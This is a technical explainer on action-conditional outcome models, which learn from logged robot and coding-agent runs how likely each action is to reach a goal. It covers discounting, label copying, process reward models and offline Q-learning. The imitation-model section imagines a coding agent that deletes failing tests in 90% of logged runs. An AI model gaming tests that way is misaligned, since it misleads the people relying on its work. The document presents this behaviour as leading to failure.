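# Learning from logged agent runs which actions lead to a goal

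## What an action-conditional outcome model predicts

An action-conditional outcome model estimates the probability that an agent will reach a stated goal, given what the agent has seen so far and an action it might take next. An agent is any system that acts step by step and observes the results, such as a robot arm guided by a camera, or a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, edit them and run tests. Engineers train the model on records of past runs, each marked as a success or a failure, instead of having the agent make new runs. They can then use its estimates to choose between actions, stop runs that are going badly, or block an action that will probably end in harm.

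The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents and rewards, and in the offline version the learner gets a fixed set of records and no further contact with the environment. The mathematics is the same for robots and language-model agents, but the vocabulary differs, so some definitions are needed first.

### Runs, logs and policies

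A *run* is one recorded sequence of observations and actions, from start to end. Many papers call it a trajectory or an episode. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, uses "rollout" for one complete execution, from receiving the issue to submitting a solution, and "trajectory" for the sequence it produces. A *log* is the fixed collection of runs used to train a model.

The *history*, written h, is everything the agent has observed and done up to the present step. In a fully observed environment, such as a puzzle with the whole board in view, the current state can stand in for the history. A coding agent never has the whole repository in view, so it matters which files it has already read. An *action* is whatever the agent does next. It can be as small as a motor command or as large as a shell command or a complete edit, depending on what the engineer finds useful.

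A *goal* is a condition that a run can meet or fail to meet, and the *outcome label* records whether the run met it. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 147,002 runs of coding agents on reported software issues. Each run is labeled 1 if the benchmark's tests showed that the agent's final patch resolved the issue, and 0 otherwise. The goal need not be the agent's own. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) painted a random empty tile blue in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The tile had no effect on the agent's reward, and they trained networks to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

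A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history so far. The *logging policy*, usually called the behaviour policy in the literature, chose the actions in the log. It can be a person, a script, a language model or a mixture of these. The *continuation policy* is the policy we assume will choose every action after the one being evaluated.

### The success probability

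The central quantity is the *success probability*, Q(h,a). It is the probability that the run reaches the goal if the agent takes action a in history h and the continuation policy π makes all later choices:

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \Pr(\text{the run reaches the goal} \mid h,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi)$$

In reinforcement learning the same letter stands for the action-value function, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define in the standard way as the total reward to expect after taking a and then following π. For one particular choice of reward the two coincide. Give a reward of 1 at the step where the run reaches the goal, end the run there, and give 0 at every other step. The total reward of a run is then 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so

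$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{success}) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{failure}) = \Pr(\text{success}).$$

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) uses this set-up for robots that grasp objects. The robot gets no reward until the last step, when it gets 1 for success or 0 for failure. Because an action's value equals the probability of success after taking it, any method that estimates action values from a log also estimates success probabilities.

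Giving zero reward until a run ends affects which policy is best. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies how to steer a random process into a target set before it falls into a failure set, as when an aircraft must reach its destination without a collision. It considers a reward of 1 for the target, −1 for failure and 0 in between, which still ranks policies by their chance of success because every run ends in one set or the other. If 1 is added to every reward, the best policy keeps the process out of both sets for as long as it can, because every step in between gives 1 while the target gives 2 only once. In a problem of fixed length, the same shift would not change the best policy.

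Averaging Q over the actions that the policy would take in h gives the *state value*, and the difference between the two is the *advantage* of an action:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}(h,a), \qquad A^{\pi}(h,a) = Q^{\pi}(h,a) - V^{\pi}(h)$$

An action can have a high success probability and still have a negative advantage. If an agent fixes an easy bug 95% of the time, an action that lowers its chance to 90% is a poor choice. On a bug it fixes 10% of the time, an action that raises its chance to 30% is an excellent choice.

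### Naming the continuation policy

These numbers are meaningful only for a specified continuation policy. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two runs on the same bug in the web framework Django, which required a one-line fix. The agents had the same tools but different language models. The agent built on GPT-4 found the correct file, but edited it many times, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's test suite, and failed. The agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times, and succeeded. The runs took 36 and 37 actions.

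Both agents had to find the right file at some point. The chance of success after opening it is presumably high if Claude 4 Sonnet continues the run and low if GPT-4 does. Two runs are far too few to estimate either probability, but these are clearly separate probabilities, so "the chance of success after opening the right file" is ambiguous unless we specify which agent continues.

In practice, people assume that later actions come from one of three policies: the logging policy, a new policy they plan to deploy, or the best possible policy. The choice can greatly change the prediction. Irpan and colleagues call an action "feasible" if the best possible policy would still have some chance of success after it, and "catastrophic" if that policy would have none. A failed run may contain many feasible actions, since bad luck or a later mistake can cause the failure. For such an action, Q may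 be near 0 under the logging policy and near 1 under the best one.

Counting how often logged runs succeed after an action estimates the chance of success if the logging policy continues from there, because that policy chose the later actions in the log. This estimate is less useful when the log combines runs from many policies. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) draws on 143,209 runs from 125 agent configurations. A model trained on all of these runs without knowing which configuration produced each one would estimate success under a mixture of 125 policies, and nobody deploys that mixture.

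### What the discount factor means

Most reinforcement learning multiplies a reward that arrives T steps from now by γ^T, where the *discount factor* γ is a number a little below 1. One common justification is economic: money now is worth more than money later. For success probabilities there is a more literal reading. Suppose that at every step, regardless of what the agent does, a random stop ends the run with probability 1 − γ. The run survives for T steps with probability γ^T. If T is the number of steps to the goal, and γ^T counts as 0 for runs that never get there, then

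$$Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}] = \Pr(\text{the run reaches the goal before the random stop}).$$

Chatterjee and colleagues derive this for the target problem. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the version for general rewards, where a discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total up to a random stopping time.

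With γ = 0.99, the stop comes after about 100 steps on average. A guaranteed success scores 0.90 if it is 10 steps away and 0.37 if it is 100 steps away, so discounting can reverse the ranking of actions by their probability of success. For example, an action that leads to the goal with probability 0.9 but takes 100 steps scores 0.33, while one that leads there with probability 0.5 in 10 steps scores 0.45. A discounted score is the wrong measure for someone who wants to know whether the agent will succeed, however long it takes.

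A discounted score does still yield a guarantee. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use the bound

$$\Pr(T \le n) \ge V_{\gamma} - \gamma^{\,n+1}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and a state value of 0.9, the agent reaches the goal within 200 steps with probability at least 0.77. This bound holds for the true value but isn't guaranteed for a trained network's estimate.

Real cut-offs rarely behave like the random stop. A coding agent that prints very large files uses up its token budget sooner, so its actions affect when the run ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* notes that a constant γ may be inaccurate in such cases. γ is also often included to help the algorithm work. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces it because the undiscounted update is not guaranteed to be a contraction,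 which would ensure that repeated updates settle on a single answer.

All this assumes that reaching the goal ends the run. If a robot arm can pass through a target position and leave it again, the discounted count of its visits can exceed 1, as Chung and colleagues point out, so the count can't be read as a probability. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives the probability that the agent is at the goal when the random stop comes, rather than the probability that it reaches the goal before then. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) and *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) both use this version. An arm that is sure to touch the target at step 10 and then leaves for good has a 0.90 probability of reaching the goal before the stop, but a probability of only about 0.009 of being there when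 the stop comes.

### Imitation models and world models

An *imitation model* learns from the same logs but predicts the action that the logging policy would take. The usual way to build one is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the logged action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this method assumes an expert produced the data. If a coding agent responded to a failing test by deleting it in 90% of the logged cases, a good imitation model gives deletion a probability of 90%, even if all of those runs failed. An outcome model trained on that log should predict a near-zero probability of success after deletion.

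A *world model* predicts the next observation, such as what the test suite will print after an edit or what the camera will show after a movement. To estimate a success probability with it, one must run the continuation policy inside the world model until the run ends, repeat this many times and calculate the fraction of runs that succeed. Chung and colleagues note that with a perfect world model one could compute the distribution of future events exactly, without a trained predictor, but they consider this impractical in most settings. An outcome model predicts the final verdict directly from the history and action. This avoids the simulation but doesn't show how the run would unfold.

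Software engineers also train verifiers to separate successful runs from failed ones, as in *SWE-Critix* (2026). A verifier uses the whole run as input, whereas an outcome model must estimate the outcome before most of the run has happened.

### A log of 1,000 runs

In an invented example, a log contains 1,000 runs by one coding agent, each an attempt to fix a reported bug. In 500 runs, the agent patched the code immediately. In the other 500, it wrote a script that reproduced the bug before patching the code. A test suite then labelled every run.

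| First action | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | 500 | 340 | 68% |
| Reproduce the bug first | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All runs | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |

At face value, Q is 0.68 for patching and 0.50 for reproducing, assuming the agent follows its usual policy afterward. The agent chose each action half the time, so V is 0.59, and the advantages are +0.09 for patching and −0.09 for reproducing. The gap of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 24, so it is hard to explain by chance.

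The table alone can't settle whether the agent should patch immediately every time. If the rates carried over, doing so would fix 680 bugs in a thousand instead of 590. But the 68% comes from runs in which the agent itself chose to patch, and the table has no runs in which it was made to patch after choosing otherwise. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how hard the bugs were. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a similar problem in 9,374 real runs, where the familiar link between long runs and failure changed direction once they compared runs on the same task.

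### Why people learn from logs

The direct way to settle the question would be to make the agent patch at once on a few hundred bugs and count how many it fixes. Such trials are often impractical. Levine and colleagues say fresh trials are expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and dangerous in driving and healthcare. They add that even where trials are feasible, a complex task may need more data than anyone would want to collect anew. Coding agents can practise safely in a sealed test environment, but they are slow. According to *SERA*, a run often needs 32,000 tokens of context or more, so a thousand fresh runs at that length would take 32 million tokens for a single comparison.

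The drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, is that a learner with only a log has no data on the consequences of actions that nobody took, and cannot collect any by trying them.

Deployed agents produce records even when no one plans to learn from them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected 38,241 conversations between users and coding agents and divided them into 151,837 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent said it was finished. They trained a model on these segments to predict success. They could establish how much of the agent's code had survived into the final version for only 4% of the segments, and whether the project had accepted the change for only 6%.

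## Labelling logged runs and fitting success directly

The simplest way to fit an outcome model is to train a network to classify runs as successes or failures. This requires a log of finished runs and a label for each one. The labels are often harder to get than the runs, judging by figures from Wang and colleagues.

### From finished runs to training examples

The procedure has four steps.

1. Label each finished run i with y = 1 if it reached the goal and y = 0 if it did not.
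2. Split the run into steps. A run of T steps gives T pairs, each made of a history and the action the agent took next.
3. Copy the run's label to every one of its pairs.
4. Train a network that takes a history and an action and outputs a number q(h,a) between 0 and 1. Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, summed over all pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\big[\,y_i \log q(h_{i,t},a_{i,t}) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-q(h_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\big]$$

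When a run's label is copied to each of its actions, the label on an action is one sample of what happened after it. If a coding agent finds the right file but botches the edit and fails, the good first step gets a 0. That step will also appear in many runs that succeeded, where it gets a 1.

### Why the output is a probability

Suppose the log contains the same history and action n times, and k of those runs succeeded. Their contribution to the loss is −k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = k/n. In the invented log of 1,000 bug-fixing runs, patching at once succeeded 340 times out of 500. The average loss over those 500 runs is 0.627 at the observed success rate, q = 0.68, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.808 at q = 0.9.

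More generally, if the true probability is p, the expected loss at q exceeds its minimum by

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero only when q = p. Not every measure of error has this property. The expected absolute error in the example is 0.68(1 − q) + 0.32q, which keeps falling until q = 1, so minimising it would turn a 68% chance into a certainty. Squared error does have its minimum at 0.68, but it limits the cost of a confident mistake to 1. Cross-entropy has no such limit.

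Long histories almost never repeat exactly, so the network has to pool similar ones, and the quality of its output depends on how well it does this. It can also memorise the training data, because if each history occurs once, reproducing every label exactly gives the lowest training loss. Engineers therefore hold back some data to check the fit. They should hold back whole runs, because if pairs from one run fall on both sides of the split, the network can identify the run and reproduce its label.

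The output estimates Q under the logging policy, because that policy chose all the later actions. This holds as long as nothing hidden from the model influenced both the action and the outcome. The estimate is called *Monte Carlo* because it averages complete outcomes and uses no earlier prediction.

A run of 100 steps supplies 100 pairs but only one independent outcome, so a log of a million pairs may hold far less information than a million independent pairs would. Long failed runs also supply more pairs than short successful ones, which makes the share of positive pairs lower than the share of successful runs.

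### The grasping experiment

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) applied this method to real robots in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of metal bins. Each arm had a two-finger gripper and a camera looking over its shoulder. People were needed only to replace the objects and switch the system on. In 2015, Pinto and Gupta had trained a grasp predictor on robot trials with less than a tenth as much data.

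The network takes two camera images, a current one and one taken before the attempt, when the gripper was not in view. It also takes a proposed gripper movement, which is written as three numbers for the displacement plus the sine and cosine of the rotation about the vertical axis. Its last layer is a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is the probability that the grasp will succeed if the gripper makes that movement and then closes.

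In an attempt of T steps, the robot records an image I_t and the gripper's pose p_t at each step. At step T it closes the gripper and checks whether it has picked anything up, which gives the label ℓ. Each step t then supplies one training example:

$$(I_t,\; p_T - p_t,\; \ell)$$

A ten-step attempt gives ten examples with different images and displacements but the same label. The full training set had about 2.9 million images.

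The action in these examples is the whole remaining displacement to the place where the gripper closed, not just the next motor command, p_{t+1} − p_t. Several policies produced the log. About half the attempts used random movements, and the rest used the latest version of the network, which the researchers updated four times. Labels for single motor commands would therefore have reflected a mixture of clumsy and skilled continuations. Labels for the whole displacement depend little on the continuation policy, because the action already fixes where the gripper will close.

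The method assumes that moving from one pose to another through a third has the same result as moving there directly. Levine and colleagues note that this assumption fails when the gripper knocks objects around on the way, but they found it a reasonable approximation.

A controller uses the network to search for a movement with a high predicted probability, starts that movement, and repeats the search two to five times a second. The researchers compared this method with three alternatives on objects not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed.

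| Method | 100 attempts, objects returned to the bin | First 30 attempts, objects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 69% | 72.5% |
| Hand-designed system with a depth camera | 35% | 50.8% |
| Same network design, one look before moving | 43% | 33.7% |
| Network with repeated looks | 20% | 17.5% |

The methods in the third and fourth rows used the same training data. The network cut failures from 69% to 43% when it chose a grasp from a single look, and most of the remaining gain came from correcting the movement while it was under way. With 100 attempts per method, the 15-point lead over the hand-designed system has a standard error of about 6 points.

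The system failed less often when trained on more data. It failed on 47.5% of its first 30 grasps when trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts, 25% when trained on half, and 17.5% when trained on all of them. However, later attempts also had more steps and came from a better policy, which succeeded about 70% of the time by the end, so the amount of data was not the only thing that changed. Every attempt took place on a flat surface, and the researchers did not expect the network to work well on shelves.

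### Where the labels come from

*Automatic checkers* label runs with the least human effort. The grasping robots used two checks. The first counted a grasp as successful if the fingers had stopped more than 1 cm apart. This often missed thin objects, so each robot also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it held, and compared the two images.

A network trained on imperfect labels learns the probability of a positive label. If a checker misses a fraction m of real successes and passes a fraction f of failures, the network converges on

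$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

A checker that misses 20% of successes and passes no failures lowers a measured success rate of 0.68 to 0.54. If it misses the same fraction for every action, the ranking of actions stays the same. The width check alone would have lowered the scores for thin objects especially, which distorts the ranking. Even perfectly accurate labels mislead if the checker measures something other than what its designers wanted.

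Some checkers give partial credit. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated agents that operate the code-hosting site GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and the database PostgreSQL. A program scored the final state of the application between 0 and 1. On Notion, the language model Qwen3-32B averaged 60.1% but fully completed only 3.6% of the tasks. An outcome model fitted to such scores would predict the expected score, which can be far from the probability of success.

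*Human judgement* can be used for goals that no program can check. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, had a person mark when a robot arm had opened a drawer or covered a knife with a cloth. The copying method needs only one judgement per run. Asking people to grade each step of a software agent's run is prohibitively expensive, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

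*Model judges* are language models used to label runs as successes or failures. They are cheap to run, but can be unreliable where success depends on the state of a complex application. Lyu and colleagues trained an agent to imitate only the runs that a model judge had labelled successful. On Notion, the judge labelled nearly all of the runs as failures, and the resulting agent completed none of the test tasks. This result covers only one judge and one application, but anyone who labels a log this way should check a sample by hand.

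### Unfinished runs and rare successes

Some runs end before they succeed or fail. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 succeed, 30 fail and 30 hit a step limit. If the limit is part of the task, the unfinished runs are failures, and the success probability is 0.40. The model then needs the number of remaining steps as an input, because the same situation is less likely to lead to success with two steps left than with twenty. Dropping the unfinished runs would give 40 out of 70, or 0.57, which is the success rate among runs that finish. The data show only that the success rate without a limit would have been between 0.40 and 0.70.

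A server crash has nothing to do with how well the agent was doing, but long runs have more chances to crash, so dropping crashed runs still biases the log towards short ones. If a crash is equally likely at every step, counting crashed runs as failures gives the discounted success probability, with the crash as the random stop.

Rare successes also make it harder to learn which actions help. If 1% of runs succeed, a classifier that always predicts failure is right 99% of the time. If one action leads to success in 1% of runs and another in 2%, it takes about 1,200 runs with each before the difference reaches two standard errors.

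A common remedy is to train on equal numbers of successes and failures, but this changes what the output means. Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to tell the steps of successful runs from those of failed runs. If P(h,a) is how often a pair occurs among the former and F(h,a) how often it occurs among the latter, the best possible output is

$$b(h,a) = \frac{P(h,a)}{P(h,a)+F(h,a)}.$$

A pair that is equally common in both groups gets 0.5, however rare success is. To recover a probability, one must put the proportion of positive pairs, ρ, back in:

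$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.02, an output of 0.8 corresponds to a success probability of only 0.075. Tsao and colleagues do not need this correction because they use the classifier to give a learning robot extra reward for progress, not to forecast success. They also found that in a simulated task, the robot learned more slowly as they replaced more of the failures in the negative class with successes, so failed runs are worth keeping.

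### The same method for language agents

Researchers on language agents use the term *process reward model* for a model that scores each step of a run. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained one for ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands to do household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent, a language model with 3 billion parameters, produced 10,000 runs. It attempted each task several times, so different runs often included the same action after the same history.

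For each such pair, Choudhury averaged the discounted outcomes of the runs that passed through it, rescaled the average to between 0 and 1, and used it as the label in the cross-entropy loss. Apart from the discounting and rescaling, this is equivalent to copying labels. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss for an average label of 0.7 is the same as the average loss over seven 1s and three 0s.

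The starting agent, already trained by supervised fine-tuning, completed 64.9% of the test games. When it proposed 16 actions at each turn and took the highest-scoring one, it completed 67.9%, or about four more games. Training the agent to prefer high-scoring actions raised its success rate to 73.9%, and to 84.3% when it also chose among 16 proposals. These gains used only the first batch of runs. Two further rounds, each with 10,000 new runs, raised the rate to 88.1%, or 91.0% with 16 proposals.

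*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method from Choudhury's earlier one of the same name. Its model also predicts the probability of eventual success after each action. At the last step of a run, the training target is the actual outcome. At earlier steps, the target mixes in the model's own predictions for later steps, a technique called temporal-difference learning. Training minimises the squared error of each prediction plus the squared error of the change in prediction from one step to the next.

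The second term is meant to measure progress. Xi and colleagues treat the change in Q between two steps as the advantage of the later action. This is correct if the environment is deterministic, because then only the agent's next choice can change the chance of success. If a web page sometimes fails to load, the change in Q also includes luck.

They tested the model on three tasks. WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million products, BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and in TextCraft the agent crafts items using Minecraft recipes. The model guided a search that kept eight partial runs at a time and tried eight next actions from each. One baseline copied each run's outcome to its steps, as in the simple method. The table gives results for a language model with 3 billion parameters, measured by success rate on WebShop and TextCraft and by average reward on BabyAI.

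| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent without search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search guided by copied labels | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search guided by AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Copied labels account for nearly all of the improvement on BabyAI and more than half of it on TextCraft. On WebShop, AgentPRM is far ahead of the copying baseline. AgentPRM's 12-point lead on TextCraft is less than two standard errors with 97 test tasks. AgentPRM differs from the baseline in its targets and its extra loss term. Removing the extra term lowered performance, so the targets alone can't explain the whole difference.

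### Restarting from the same point

In software environments, an engineer can also label an action by saving the state after it, letting the agent finish the task from there many times, and counting the successes. *AgentRM* (2025) does this for WebShop, ALFWorld and a science game, averaging the outcomes of several complete runs from each new state. If the true chance of success is 50%, sixteen restarts estimate it with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, whereas a single logged run gives only a 0 or a 1. Restarts can also test actions that never occur in the log.

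A robot can seldom make sixteen attempts from the same state, because nobody can put a heap of objects back into exactly the same position, with the same contacts and friction, each time. Each grasp attempt therefore gave one outcome for one arrangement of the bin, and the network had to pool outcomes from similar arrangements.

Software doesn't always allow restarts either. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file, which an agent cannot undo to try again. Lyu and colleagues add that repeated runs on live services cost money and run into rate limits. Restarting also means running new trials, and avoiding those is the main attraction of learning from a log.

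Xi and colleagues compared their method with labels from 16 restarts per step. The restarts used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and led to slightly worse results. But the comparison isn't a fair test of Monte Carlo averaging, because Xi and colleagues followed earlier work and labelled an action 1 if *any* of the 16 restarts succeeded. Under that rule, an action with a 10% chance of success gets a 1 about 81% of the time. Averaging the same 16 outcomes would have estimated the actual probability without any more restarts.

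### Inferring the goal afterwards

*Hindsight relabelling* replaces a failed run's original goal with one the run did reach. If a robot was told to put a cup on the left shelf but put it on the right one, the run is relabelled as a success at putting the cup on the right shelf. Lyu and colleagues trace the idea to hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017.

Relabelling runs only with the goals they reached biases an outcome model towards success. Suppose 100 runs end at ten shelves, ten runs at each. If the engineer relabels every run with the shelf it reached, the log has ten examples for the third shelf, all successful, and the fitted probability is 1, although the true rate is 0.1. The other 90 runs are the missing failures, and the engineer has to add them by pairing runs with goals they did not reach.

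Lyu and colleagues use relabelling where there is no checker. Their log contains about 8,500 runs in which Qwen3-32B used GitHub, Notion or PostgreSQL. They discard runs that hit the turn limit and keep the rest, whether or not they succeeded. They remove the agent's written reasoning, since it may describe things the agent did not do. A language model then edits the original task to match what the agent completed, using a list of the changes that went through and the record of tool calls and responses.

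Next, each action gets a weight. If L_t is how improbable the edited task seems to a language model after it has read the first t steps (the negative log-probability), the weight of step t is

$$w_t = L_{t-1} - L_t.$$

An action gets a large weight if the action and its result make the edited task much easier to guess. Negative weights become zero, and the rest determine how strongly the agent learns to imitate each logged action. A failed call usually provides little information about what the run achieved, so it has little influence.

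Training raised the average completion rate from 9.5% to 18.2%, while the agent trained on judge-approved runs reached 12.3%. On Notion, using the edited tasks rather than the originals raised completion from 7.1% to 14.2%. The test sets are small, and the reported percentages fit 28 tasks each for GitHub and Notion and 21 for PostgreSQL. That would mean completed tasks rose from 7 to 15 overall, and that using the edited tasks added two on Notion. The average partial-credit score also rose, from 49.0 to 58.7, which makes it less likely that the improvement was due to chance alone.

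This training produces a better policy but no estimate of success. The weights measure how much an action reveals about the task, which can differ from how much it helped. A necessary login, for example, may reveal almost nothing. The editing also removes the parts of each task that the agent failed to complete, so the edited log contains almost only successes. Fitting an outcome model would also require failures, and identifying those takes the kind of verdict that was already missing.

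## Combining evidence from different runs by temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, which Xi and colleagues used in AgentPRM, scores an action by the estimated value of the situation it leads to. Every run that passed through that situation contributes to the estimate, including runs that reached it through different actions. Copying labels, by contrast, scores an action only by what happened later in the same run.

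### The recursion

After action a in history h, the next step either reaches the goal or doesn't. If it doesn't, the chance of success from then on is the state value of the new history, h′. Therefore

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) = p_1 + (1-p_1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(h')\big],$$

where p₁ is the probability that the next step reaches the goal, and the expectation covers the histories that may follow if it does not. V is 0 once a run has failed for good. For example, an action that reaches the goal immediately 10% of the time, and otherwise leads to a situation with a value of 0.5, has a success probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

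This is the *Bellman equation* for success probabilities. Discounting multiplies the whole right-hand side by γ. Many papers leave the final reward undiscounted and multiply only the second term, which makes every score larger by a factor of 1/γ.

Nobody knows the true V, so training uses the network's current estimate in its place. For each logged step, the score of the logged action moves towards the target

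$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the next step reached the goal} \\ 0 & \text{if the run ended there in failure} \\ \hat V(h') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The estimate usually comes from an older copy of the network, called the *target network*, so that the targets don't change with every update. Using a model's own predictions as training targets is called *bootstrapping*.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces temporal-difference learning to Sutton (1988). The temporal-difference target varies less than a complete outcome because it depends on chance events in only one step, rather than in the whole rest of the run, but it is biased while the estimate of V is wrong. In Sutton's test on a random walk over five states, temporal-difference learning converged faster than averaging complete outcomes and needed less data.

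### Two runs through the same state

Suppose a log has only two runs. Run 1 goes from A to B and then fails. Run 2 goes from C to B and then succeeds. The environment is fully observed, and the runs took different actions at B.

Direct fitting gives the action at A a score of 0, because its only run failed. The recursion first scores the two actions at B, which get 0 and 1. The logging policy took each of them once, so the value of B is 1/2, and the action at A gets 1/2 as well. If the agent will take the better action whenever it reaches B, the value of B is 1 instead. This is the assumption behind *Q-learning*, whose update, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, replaces the average over next actions with a maximum:

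$$\hat V(h') = \max_{a'} \hat Q(h',a').$$

| Method | Action at A | Action at C |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fitting | 0 | 1 |
| Recursion, logging policy continues | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recursion, better action at B | 1 | 1 |

No run in the log went from A to the goal, but in the last row, the first half of run 1 and the second half of run 2 form such a route. Researchers call this *stitching*. Lei and colleagues use almost the same example and also get 1/2.

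Two runs are too few to make any of these numbers reliable. Suppose a larger log has two runs that went from A to B and failed, and 998 other runs through B, of which 600 succeeded. Direct fitting still gives 0, while the recursion gives 0.6. If the chance of success depends only on being at B, 0.6 is a much better estimate, because two runs would both fail by luck 16% of the time.

The recursion gives a wrong estimate for A, however, if runs from A reach B with a disadvantage not recorded in the model's input, such as an almost empty token budget. Direct fitting would eventually correct for this with more runs through A.

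For a language-model agent, "A then B" and "C then B" are different histories, so the two runs never reach exactly the same state. The recursion combines them only to the extent that the network gives similar values to similar histories. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path seldom does. Most realistic tasks are closer to the second case.

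### Errors from actions missing in the log

When the logging policy continues, the targets require scores only for actions in the log. *SeeQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, SARSA, which uses the action the run took next. Taking the maximum requires a score for every possible action in h′, but the log may contain only one of them. The network still outputs scores for the others. Some of these are too high, and the maximum tends to select them.

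The error then spreads to earlier steps. Suppose ten actions are available at every step, each with a true success probability of 0.5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores averages 0.65. This becomes the target for actions one step earlier, where ten new errors raise the average highest score to about 0.81. One step before that, it reaches 0.96.

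An agent that could run new trials would choose the overrated action, fail, and record the failure, but an agent learning from a fixed log can't correct its scores this way. Overrated actions also cause mistakes when an agent chooses among scored actions at run time, but each error there affects only one decision. In training, each error raises the scores of all the steps that lead to the overrated action.

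### Conservative and implicit Q-learning

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a penalty to the temporal-difference loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(Q(h,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(h,a')} - Q(h,a)\Big]$$

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action scores well above the logged one. Minimising it lowers the other actions' scores, the highest ones most, and raises the logged action's score. Suppose there are only two actions, a logged one that scores 0.6 and an unseen one that scores 0.9. The penalty's gradient then lowers the unseen score and raises the logged score, with magnitude 0.57α for each.

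The penalty also lowers the scores of actions that appear in the log but are rare. If two actions both have a target of 0.60, and the logging policy takes one 10% of the time and the other 90%, then with α = 0.05 the loss is smallest when the rare action scores about 0.42 and the common one about 0.62. This caution is useful for choosing actions, but the scores are no longer estimates of success probabilities.

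*Implicit Q-learning*, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, avoids scoring unseen actions during training. It fits a separate network for V, using only logged actions, with an *expectile* loss:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\;u^2\,\big], \qquad u = \bar Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(r + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a))^2\big]$$

The bar marks the target network, r is 1 if the step reached the goal and 0 otherwise, and V(h′) is 0 once the run has ended. At τ = 0.5, the first loss is ordinary squared error, and V is the average score of the logged actions. *Transitive RL* (2025) notes that this yields the value of the logging policy. At τ = 0.7, the loss weights actions that score above V by 0.7 and those that score below it by 0.3, which pulls V up towards the better logged actions.

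In the two-run example, the logged actions at B score 0 and 1, and the loss is smallest when V(B) = τ. Ignoring the discount, the action at A therefore also scores τ, which is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for the three settings. Lei and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, the value that minimizes this kind of loss approaches the best score among the logged actions, which may be well below the best possible score.

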